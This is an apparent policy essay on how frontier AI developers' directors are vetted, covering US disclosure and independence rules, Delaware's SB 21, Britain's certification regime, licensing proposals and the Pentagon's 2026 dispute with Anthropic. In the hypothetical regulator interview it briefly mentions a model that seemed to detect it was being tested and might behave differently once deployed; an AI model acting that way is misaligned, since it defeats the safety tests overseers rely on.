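A second rule, eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, requires a company to name each director and nominee who is independent by the standards that apply to the company. It must also describe the types of relationship that the board considered and judged compatible with independence, though it can often leave out the amounts.

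Item 407 also requires a company to disclose what kind of person or firm recommended a new candidate, such as a shareholder, the chief executive or a search firm. Anthropic and OpenAI left this out when they announced their recent directors. Now that Anthropic is listed, it will have to disclose more. But the requirement covers only candidates whom the nominating committee puts on the company's voting card, so it may not cover directors whom the trust elects with its own share.

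These rules don't apply to a developer that has never sold shares to the public. Such a company need not publish its directors' careers or legal history, or say which of them it considers independent. OpenAI Group is in this position until it lists its shares, except for what it promised the attorneys general. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so it must file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. The return shows each director's pay and average weekly hours, and gives the number of independent directors without naming them.

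### What an outsider can check

The components of fitness differ greatly in how easily outsiders can check them. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Claim about a director | How an outsider can test it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees and past jobs | Ask the university or employer; compare old filings and news reports | Why the person left a job |
| Legal history | Search court and regulatory records | Private settlements and complaints that went no further |
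| Available time | Count other directorships; look for poor attendance in the proxy statement | Whether the director reads the papers |
| Financial ties | Read the disclosed shareholdings and business dealings | Private investments, smaller dealings and favours |
| Judgment | Study decisions the person made in earlier jobs | How the person argues in a closed meeting |
| Commitment to the mission | Compare the person's statements with past conduct | What the person will do when the mission becomes expensive |

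Outsiders can settle a claim about a degree quickly. Scott Thompson became chief executive and a director of Yahoo in January 2012, and the company's filings credited him with a degree in accounting and computer science. That May, the hedge fund Third Point, which owned almost 6% of Yahoo and wanted seats on its board, wrote in a public letter that his college had confirmed that his degree was in accounting only. The college did not award computer science degrees until four years after he graduated.

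Yahoo first called this an "inadvertent error", but Thompson left ten days after the letter. Patti Hart, the director who had led the search that found him, also had a misdescribed degree and decided not to stand for re-election.

Third Point made a simple inquiry and found the false degree claim that Yahoo's board had missed. But the fund had money and board seats to gain from asking, and few people have a similar reason to investigate directors at a company they can't influence. The degree also had little bearing on whether Thompson could run Yahoo. The public can check where Halvorsen studied, but a certificate can't establish whether she would vote to delay a dangerous model, which matters much more to the public.

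### When a board calls its own members independent

Financial and personal ties are harder to judge than degrees, because someone has to decide how much they matter. The stock exchanges leave most of that decision to the board. Nasdaq's rules automatically disqualify a director from being called independent for certain ties, such as having worked for the company in the past three years or being an executive of a customer that provides more than 5% of the company's revenue. An AI developer with $40 billion in revenue could receive $2 billion a year from a director's employer without triggering the 5% rule. The board would then have to decide whether the relationship interfered with the director's judgment.

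A court can disagree with a board about whether its directors are independent, as litigation over Tesla shows. In 2018 Tesla asked shareholders to approve a pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion to its chief executive, Elon Musk. Its proxy statement described the directors who had negotiated the plan as independent. The shareholders approved the plan, and Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued.

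In January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's specialist business court, cancelled the plan. She found that key directors were not independent of Musk and that the proxy statement had misled shareholders about this. Antonio Gracias, a member of the pay committee, had done business with Musk for about twenty years and gone on holiday with him. Shareholders could have learned of some of these ties from the press, but Tornetta needed more than five years, sworn testimony and a trial to show that the directors were not independent.

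Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in December 2025. It ruled that cancelling the whole plan was the wrong remedy and awarded $1 in damages. The court did not overturn or endorse McCormick's findings about the directors.

By then the state legislature had made such findings harder to obtain. Under SB 21, signed in March 2025, if a listed company's board decides that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, courts must presume that the director has no conflict of interest in a transaction, unless the director is a party to it. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship.

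The presumption matters most when a company does business with its controlling shareholder. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have such deals approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors or by the disinterested minority shareholders. Approval that meets the law's conditions protects the directors and the controlling shareholder from damages. A board's assessment of its own members can therefore affect whether a challenge to the deal succeeds.

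Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, soon challenged the law. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that he sued over a $117 million purchase of assets from the company's controlling shareholder. He argued that SB 21 unlawfully limited the business court's powers and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). Neither argument dealt specifically with the presumption of independence, which remains in force.

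The law also applies to deals made before it passed, unless a lawsuit over them had been filed by 17 February 2025. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues, 2026) places the ruling among several that protect Delaware's reputation with business while companies have been moving their incorporation to other states. Tesla reincorporated in Texas in 2024.

Anthropic's board can now benefit from the presumption because the company is listed. OpenAI Group is also a Delaware company but is not listed, so a court would examine its directors' ties without presuming anything in their favour.

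There is a decent case for SB 21, since directors of large companies know many people and shouldn't have to defend every acquaintance in court. Tornetta's evidence about Gracias might have been strong enough even under the new test. But a shareholder now needs strong facts near the start of a case, before most of the evidence has come out.

SB 21 also narrowed the records that shareholders can inspect before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The list includes the questionnaires that directors fill in about their independence. A shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to see them, although the company can insist on confidentiality. This might let an Anthropic shareholder, but not a journalist, learn how a director described their ties to a supplier.

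### The British firms that certify their own staff

Britain has run a large self-certification scheme since 2016 as part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the government introduced after the financial crisis so that individuals would answer for what went wrong at banks. Regulators approve the most senior people, while firms decide who is fit among the staff below them who could still do significant harm.

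According to Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK Senior Managers And Certification Regime*, a firm must by law certify people as "fit and proper" before they do a certified job, and reassess them every year. It must also keep records, obtain references from previous employers, and give reasons to anyone it refuses. The public can look up certified staff online. The scheme covers about 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

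The evidence on how well it works is mixed and rather thin. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the whole regime in 2020. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the PRA surveyed only 120 firms, fewer than a tenth of those it regulates. Firms may also hesitate to tell their own supervisor that its rules don't work.

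A 2019 review by the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), was less positive about the certified level. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes SM&CR banking review* (2019), some firms had implemented the regime less well below their senior managers, and the quality and timeliness of references from former employers varied.

Firms rarely reported misconduct by the people they had certified. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* gives a total of 104 notifications to the PRA in about four and a half years, which the regulator called "modest". Bankers may have behaved well, or employers may have been reluctant to report people they had recently declared fit. The total is consistent with either explanation, and none of the evidence compares certified staff with similar uncertified staff.

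In April 2026 the government decided to remove the scheme from legislation. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that most respondents to its consultation agreed, and that several described the certificate as a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. Many respondents were firms that would save money, so their support is unsurprising. Still, a manager who must renew hundreds of certificates every year is unlikely to reconsider each person carefully. A small minority argued that the scheme encourages accountability below the top level and that smaller firms might let standards slip without it.

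The two regulators published detailed plans on 22 October. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains that the plans would end annual certification and remove certified staff from the public register. Firms would still have to check a person's honesty and competence on appointment, and again whenever they had reason to. The FCA accepts that the change could introduce risk and has asked whether to keep parts of the scheme, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026).

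The scheme remains in force for now. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the bill that would allow the main changes had not become law by late November 2026. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the regulators hope to publish final rules by 30 June 2027 and bring them in about six months later.

The cost argument against certification is much weaker for AI companies. Katten puts the expected saving from ending the scheme at £133 million a year, or roughly £960 for each certified person. The five leading American developers have only a few dozen directors in total, and the companies could easily afford to check them even at a hundred times that cost. The complaint that certificates become a formality is more serious, because a board that has worked with someone for years may find it awkward to question their fitness again.

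The October plans would also let banks appoint the chairs of their risk, audit and pay committees without the regulatory approval now required. The bank would check these directors itself, put a named senior manager in charge of the checks and notify the regulator. Regulators could still insist on approving someone if they had serious concerns about how the firm was run.

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that the reforms could let unsuitable people through. Some respondents told the Treasury that local managers might give in to pressure from group headquarters to accept a weak candidate. At a founder-controlled AI company, the pressure would come from the founders.

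British banks would also still have a supervisor that can ask for their files and question the manager who ran the checks. No public authority routinely examines how AI developers vet their directors in this way, so the public would have to rely much more on the company's word when Anthropic or OpenAI issued a certificate.

### Who could punish a false certificate

Securities law offers the strongest existing penalty for false claims about a director. If a company makes a materially false claim of this kind in a prospectus or proxy statement, the Securities and Exchange Commission can take action against it and investors can sue. The ban on fraud also covers private share sales, so OpenAI can't legally lie to its investors about a director, though it can say nothing to the public.

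These laws work better against false statements of fact than against bad opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it misleads investors by leaving out facts about how it reached the opinion. A court could check a claim by Halvorsen's company that she had run airline safety for nine years, but if the company wrote that she was fit to serve, the court would mostly ask whether the committee believed it.

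A certificate is easier to enforce if it records what the committee did, because a statement like "We spoke to four former colleagues and reviewed her investments" is either true or false. But securities law exists to protect investors, so a hospital harmed by an AI model couldn't use it to sue over a false statement about a director.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects the wider public. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

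SB 53 has no separate rule on claims about directors, so whether it covers a falsehood would depend on the claim. If a developer announced that Halvorsen's committee reviewed every model before release, when the committee had never met, the law would probably apply because the statement misrepresents how the company manages catastrophic risk. A false claim that she had an engineering degree would be a harder case unless the company presented the degree as a reason to trust its safety decisions. A lie about her shares in a chip supplier would probably fall outside the law unless the safety framework promised that committee members would have no such ties.

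The attorney general could also try California's general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, which he is already using against OpenAI. That law covers more than catastrophic risk, but he would have to show that the claim was likely to deceive the public.

Penalties can also make companies promise less. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older safety policy. For example, the older policy provides for outside parties to evaluate models, while the new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A company facing a fine for false claims about its directors could likewise protect itself by certifying only that each one "brings relevant experience".

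## How would a licensing regulator vet directors?

No public official approves the directors of an AI developer. Officials in several countries approve the directors of banks, and the US government approves some directors of defence contractors. A licensing regulator for AI could use the same procedures, but it would need a new law, because existing AI laws mostly regulate what companies do rather than who sits on their boards.

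### What present rules ask of boards

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the company. The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (roughly, one of the most capable models) must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and impose fines. A voluntary code of practice asks these companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level up to the board, but each company chooses who holds that responsibility.

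American state laws also concentrate on safety practices. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the state summaries of some risk assessments, and let employees report dangers anonymously. An earlier version of the bill also required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois has since become the first state to require such audits, starting in 2028 under SB 315.

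New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports. According to bill text from the New York State Senate, the office in charge of them is part of the Department of Financial Services. That department also licenses cryptocurrency companies and requires background reports on their senior officers, so it has experience vetting people. But the RAISE Act doesn't appear to require it to vet the directors of AI developers.

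California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have had the attorney general choose private certifiers for AI developers. They would have examined how a company handled risk, but not whether its directors were fit. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in court.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI companies agreed to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists these as technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. But the accord is voluntary, each company designates its own committee, and no official checks the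 members under any of the four layers.

A company could comply with all these rules while its directors understood little of what the auditors told them.

### Proposals to license developers

Most proposals would have the regulator license a model or a company. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that only the highest-risk AI activities warrant licensing. It considered requiring a licence to release a model widely, and perhaps another to develop it, since a model might do harm before its release.

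*Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licence that depended on a company's programmes for managing risk, testing models, governing data and reporting incidents. None of these conditions restricted who could be a director.

Representative Pramila Jayapal went further in October 2026, proposing that every AI company should need a federal charter, modelled partly on national bank charters. Companies that broke their charter's terms would have to shut down, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and each charter would need fresh approval every ten years.

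Rep. Pramila Jayapal's plan reserves board seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Reserving these seats doesn't ensure that anyone vets the people who fill them. For example, a developer could give the safety seat to a specialist who had relied on its research grants for ten years. It isn't clear who would choose these directors or whether the proposed charter authority could reject one. Supervisors do screen the proposed directors of new national banks, so a charter system based on banking could easily include the same check.

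The charter plan is not yet a bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and list its staff's technical qualifications. The bill would not license the developers' directors.

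The assessors could still affect who serves on a board. They would judge a developer's governance as well as its safety framework, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. An assessor might report that nobody on the safety committee could interpret a test result, which would put some pressure on the company to find a director who could.

### One candidate from start to finish

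Suppose Congress creates an AI regulator with power over board appointments and takes most of the regulator's procedure from British banking law. A developer wants to appoint Ruth Halvorsen, the hypothetical airline safety chief.

The company applies for approval before it announces the appointment. The application describes the job, which includes a seat on the safety committee, and explains how the company vetted Halvorsen. She fills in a questionnaire much like a nominating committee's, except that lying on it is a crime.

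The regulator compares Halvorsen's answers with police and court records and asks her former employers for their files. It finds a confidential settlement that the company's search firm missed. The airline had paid an engineer who said Halvorsen ignored his warning about a faulty part. The regulator orders the airline to hand over the file, which shows that she grounded the aircraft within a day and that the settlement was mostly about the engineer's pay. Without the file, a cautious official might have held the rumour against her.

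Two officials and an outside expert on model testing then interview Halvorsen. They show her a report on an unnamed model that passed its safety tests but seemed to detect that it was being tested. She asks who designed the tests and whether anyone has repeated them, as a good safety director should. But she doesn't realise that such a model might behave differently once customers are using it.

The regulator has three months to decide, as in Britain, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested. It approves Halvorsen on the condition that she sell her shares in a chip supplier before her first board meeting and complete technical training within six months.

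If the regulator had planned to refuse her, it would first have had to send her and the company its reasons and consider their replies. Either could then have appealed a refusal to an independent tribunal.

Two years later, the regulator learns that Halvorsen has bought shares in another supplier and voted on its contract. After giving her another warning and a chance to appeal, it withdraws its approval, and she has to leave the board. British regulators can also ban an unfit person from working anywhere in finance.

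### Approving a director or only objecting

Congress could instead give the regulator only a power to object. Halvorsen would then join the board when the deadline passed unless an official had objected, whereas a prior approval rule would keep her off until an official approved her.

Under American bank law, a bank in serious financial trouble must notify its federal supervisor before adding a director. The supervisor then has up to 90 days to block the appointment by objecting to the person's competence, experience, character or integrity. Healthy, established banks can generally appoint directors without giving notice.

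The choice between prior approval and a power to object matters most if the regulator is short of staff. A backlog leaves board seats empty if directors need prior approval, but lets them join unchecked if the regulator only has a power to object.

An empty seat can also change who controls a company. Anthropic's trust lost its working majority when Jay Kreps left the board, and a four-month wait for official approval of his successor would have prolonged that gap. Giving the regulator a fixed period in which to object, instead of requiring its approval, would limit this problem, though an official who hadn't finished reviewing a candidate might object to gain time.

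### What bank approvals can tell us

Britain's two financial regulators approve a bank's chair and chief executive, among others, and the European Central Bank (ECB) assesses the directors of the euro area's largest banks. The ECB considers each person's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. Assessing the whole board's skills would suit AI developers, because few people understand model testing, finance and government equally well. At Anthropic, a regulator could ask whether at least one of the two members of the safety and risk committee can challenge a technical report, without expecting every director to do so.

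European guidelines allow up to four months for these assessments, compared with the British limit of three, which the government wants to cut to two. The ECB has typically handled about two thousand assessments a year and formally rejects very few candidates.

A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a supervisor receives 1,000 applications in a year and refuses two, while banks withdraw another 40 after awkward interviews. The official refusal rate is 0.2%, but the supervisor has stopped 4.2% of the candidates. It may also have discouraged banks from proposing others, who don't appear in any statistics. But a supervisor that approved almost everyone without looking closely could report the same 0.2%. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know why banks withdrew candidates and how the approved directors later performed.

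One British approval went badly wrong. Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, became chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. The regulator interviewed him, knew about his lack of experience, and relied on two experienced deputy chairs to make up for it. In 2013 the bank turned out to have a £1.5 billion capital shortfall. Flowers told a parliamentary committee that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it had about £47 billion. The regulator banned him from the industry in 2018.

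The regulator had noticed Flowers's main weakness and approved him anyway. He did not cause all the bank's problems, and one case can't show how often approvals fail. But an AI regulator could make the same mistake with a well-known chief executive who knows little about AI, trusting the other directors to supply the expertise.

AI developers also appoint too few directors for a regulator to learn much from statistics about whether its vetting works. If the five leading American companies had 50 directors between them and each served five years, the regulator would see about ten new candidates a year. It could examine each one carefully, but even after a decade nobody could say with much confidence whether its approvals had improved the boards.

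### The directors of foreign-owned defence contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency approves certain directors of American companies that do classified work but have foreign owners. This approval is meant to stop the owners from gaining access to secrets or interfering with the work.

The agency chooses an arrangement based on how much influence the foreign owner has. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps some seats on the board, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to American proxy holders, who oversee the company with very little involvement from the owner. The owner still receives the profits and keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the business.

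The procedure follows Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The contractor or its foreign owner proposes candidates, who must be US citizens living in the country. They must have no previous involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the owner unless the agency makes an exception. Before candidates can receive a security clearance, government investigators look into matters such as their finances, criminal records and foreign contacts. Directors whom the agency approves accept formal duties to protect classified information and report regularly to the agency. The owner can't dismiss an outside director at will, because the agency also has a say in removals.

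This arrangement lets the owner suggest names but keeps it from deciding alone who will restrain it. The independence rule is far stricter than a stock exchange's. A similar rule for AI developers would probably have kept Roelof Botha, whom Musk hired at PayPal in 2000, from serving as an independent director of SpaceX. But it would also have excluded Paul Christiano from the OpenAI Foundation, because he used to work at OpenAI. AI developers would have a much smaller pool of outside experts than defence contractors, which can often recruit retired officers and officials who have never worked for them.

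The agency needs to know whether a person can keep secrets and resist a foreign owner. Investigators can find useful evidence on both, but a director's judgment about a dangerous model is much harder to investigate.

### What a regulator would do better

A regulator's greatest practical advantage is that it can demand records. It could order OpenAI and BNY, the bank run by OpenAI director Robin Vince, to produce any contract between them, and check whether Reed Hastings still owned shares in Microsoft when he joined Anthropic's board. Trustees and nominating committees can ask a candidate about such things, but they can't force a former employer or business partner to answer.

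A regulator could also apply one test of independence to every developer, replacing each board's judgment of its own members. Directors with the same ties would then get the same result at every company.

The case for a regulator is strongest at Meta and SpaceX, where one founder controls the vote and no trust or nonprofit parent can resist him. A regulator could reject a founder's unqualified friend, which no one else outside the company can do now. The founder would still choose whom to nominate, but the regulator could insist on a minimum level of fitness.

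### What a regulator would do badly

The regulator might lack the expertise to judge candidates. People who can tell a good safety director from a merely confident one often work for AI developers, which pay far more than governments. If the regulator hired them, many would have old colleagues among the candidates or hope to return to the industry. The regulator could still vet candidates well for honesty and conflicts of interest, which take less technical knowledge to investigate.

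Outsiders would also learn little about the regulator's reasoning. A public register could show that the regulator had approved Halvorsen on 3 May, but probably not what her former employer said or how she did in the interview. Publishing a summary of the checks and conditions would help. But if the regulator published its reasons for refusing people, good candidates might not apply, to avoid public embarrassment. The public would therefore have to trust the regulator for some of the information it now has to trust companies to provide.

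Official approval can make other people less careful. A nominating committee may check candidates less thoroughly if it expects the regulator to catch any problems, and investors may treat approval as proof that a director is good. If a director later fails, the company can say that the government approved her. The officials who approved her may also be slow to withdraw approval, since that would mean admitting a mistake.

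Fear of such mistakes could make officials too cautious about whom they approve, because the press would notice if an unusual candidate failed as a director, but almost nobody would notice if the regulator rejected an excellent one. A former bank chief executive might therefore win approval more easily than a young researcher who had publicly criticised the company's safety work, even if the board needed the researcher more.

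### Which agency could do it

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, has the most relevant technical knowledge. It has no power to approve directors, and its budget is only $15 million a year. A draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal government scale, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Even then, it would need investigators and a law giving it power over board seats. Conflicts of interest would also be a difficulty, as Christiano's recusal at the centre shows.

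Bank supervisors and the defence-security agency know how to investigate people but have less experience of judging AI risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces disclosure rules and does not judge whether directors are fit to serve. Congress could ask the AI centre to assess technical competence and another agency to check records and finances. This would use each agency's existing skills but might slow decisions.

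In the European Union, the AI Office would be the obvious choice. It already deals with the leading developers and has powers over the models they sell in Europe. To vet directors, it would need new legal powers and staff with the kind of experience the European Central Bank has from vetting bank directors. The larger problem is that most of the leading companies are American. The EU could require them to have approved directors before they sell in its market, but the United States might see this as an attempt to choose the boards of its companies.

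Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and employs people who understand them, but it relies largely on developers' cooperation and has no legal power to license them. The financial regulators have the legal power and experience to vet directors, but only in finance. A British law could cover the directors of Google DeepMind's London company, but Alphabet's board in California could still overrule them. British regulators partly address this problem in banking by also approving people at a foreign parent who have significant influence over how a British bank operates.

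Any of these governments would also have to decide whether to vet the people who choose directors. In Britain, anyone who acquires 10% or more of a bank's shares or votes needs official approval. Anthropic's trust holds a single share, so an AI law would have to be based on power over board seats instead. Such a rule could cover Anthropic's trustees and founders as well as the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

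## How could a government misuse a power over appointments?

An official who can refuse a company's directors might use that power to silence a critic, win a contract dispute or please a president. No American official has this power over AI developers yet, so the evidence comes from related cases. The closest is the government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's models.

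### Five routes of abuse

The most obvious abuse is to refuse to approve a critic. Suppose Ruth Halvorsen, the hypothetical airline safety chief, has written an article opposing the use of AI to choose military targets. An official who dislikes the article probably wouldn't mention it, and would instead write that she lacks "sound judgment". That might be enough to block her appointment if the law lists sound judgment among its criteria.

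An official can also press a company to appoint the government's allies, for example by hinting that Halvorsen's approval would go more smoothly if the other vacant seat went to a friend of the president. The Trump administration made a broader demand of this kind in April 2025, when it set terms for maintaining Harvard University's federal funding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government's Cancelling Harvard Contracts Violated First Amendment, Judge Rules* (2025) quotes the terms, which included changes to hiring and an audit of students, faculty and leadership for "viewpoint diversity".

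Harvard refused, and within hours the administration froze $2.2 billion in grants. That September, a federal judge ruled that the freeze was unconstitutional retaliation. She found that most of the demands had little to do with antisemitism, the government's stated concern, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Court victory for Harvard in research funding fight* (2025), the university's own account. The administration said it would appeal.

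Delaying an appointment is less risky for an official than refusing it, because the developer has no refusal to appeal. If the developer is negotiating a government contract while Halvorsen's approval is pending, the delay can put pressure on it without anyone saying that the two are connected.

A government could pressure sitting directors by threatening to withdraw its approval. Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors. If a regulator withdrew approval from two of them just before a vote on releasing a model, the three directors elected under the founders' control would outnumber the trust's remaining two. The trust could elect replacements, but they would need approval too. A private threat might change a director's vote without anyone losing a seat.

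A power over appointments can influence who is chosen even if the official never uses it. A nominating committee that expects trouble may leave a candidate like Halvorsen off its list and pick someone the government will like. Chris Liddell, a former Trump official, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, while the company was negotiating with the Pentagon. If Anthropic hoped his appointment would win goodwill, it was disappointed two weeks later. Liddell had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft, which made him a plausible choice under any president, so outsiders can't tell whether politics played a part.

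### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

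On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and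 baseless'* (2026).

The written justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and approved by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Its complaints included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law allowed.

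The appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on the other law, upholding that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy.

Part of the difference is in the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Washington majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress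 had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Neither case was clearly over by late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

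In California, the government appealed the temporary order in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after that ruling, reports a permanent injunction in California and no further action there.

### Motive and remedy

In that dispute, the government objected to Anthropic's contract terms and public statements, not its choice of directors. But a company that challenged a politically motivated refusal of a director would have the same difficulty proving the motive and getting a useful remedy.

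Lin had unusually good evidence of motive. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". The government had also changed its story, first claiming that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, then conceding that the company had no access to models once the Pentagon had deployed them. Even so, two of the three judges in Washington saw the case as a contract dispute rather than retaliation, as Lin had. If an official quietly refused Halvorsen for "poor judgment", a court would have far less evidence of motive.

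Careful earlier vetting did not protect Anthropic either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also approves some directors of foreign-owned defence contractors, had given the company a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review. Hegseth's department produced its case against the company in a few days.

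Anthropic won its first court order quickly, 17 days after suing, but by then more than a hundred business customers had asked about the measures, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's final ruling stops the broad punishment but leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out, the government needed only one win to put contractors that use Claude at risk.

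A director whom the regulator refused would be harder to compensate. A court could order the regulator to reconsider Halvorsen, but by then she might have taken another job, and the board might already have voted on the model she would have wanted to delay.

### Government power at U.S. Steel and TikTok

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", a single share with special powers. The two companies announced that it lets the government appoint one independent director. Most of the other board seats don't depend on the government, but the chief executive and a majority of the board must be US citizens.

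The golden share also gives the government a veto over some decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early. U.S. Steel's charter gives this veto to Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Company charters very rarely name a politician.

The veto has probably mattered more than the board seat. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that the government would use its rights to block it. This was not necessarily an abuse, because protecting jobs was one of the share's declared purposes. But a government with a similar share in an AI developer could stop or permit a model's release directly, so it would have little need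 to influence a director's vote.

The government has less formal power over TikTok's American business. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the business or face a ban, and left the president to decide whether a deal met the law's terms. Trump postponed enforcement several times while the parties negotiated, then approved a plan for a joint venture in September 2025. White House officials said the government would take neither a golden share nor a board seat, but they also said six of the seven directors would be Americans.

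The venture began in January 2026 with a seven-member, majority-American board. Its main investors include the software company Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump. This doesn't show that the White House chose any director, but a president can influence a board without a power to appoint anyone. He could reject a deal whose owners he disliked, and the owners choose most of the directors.

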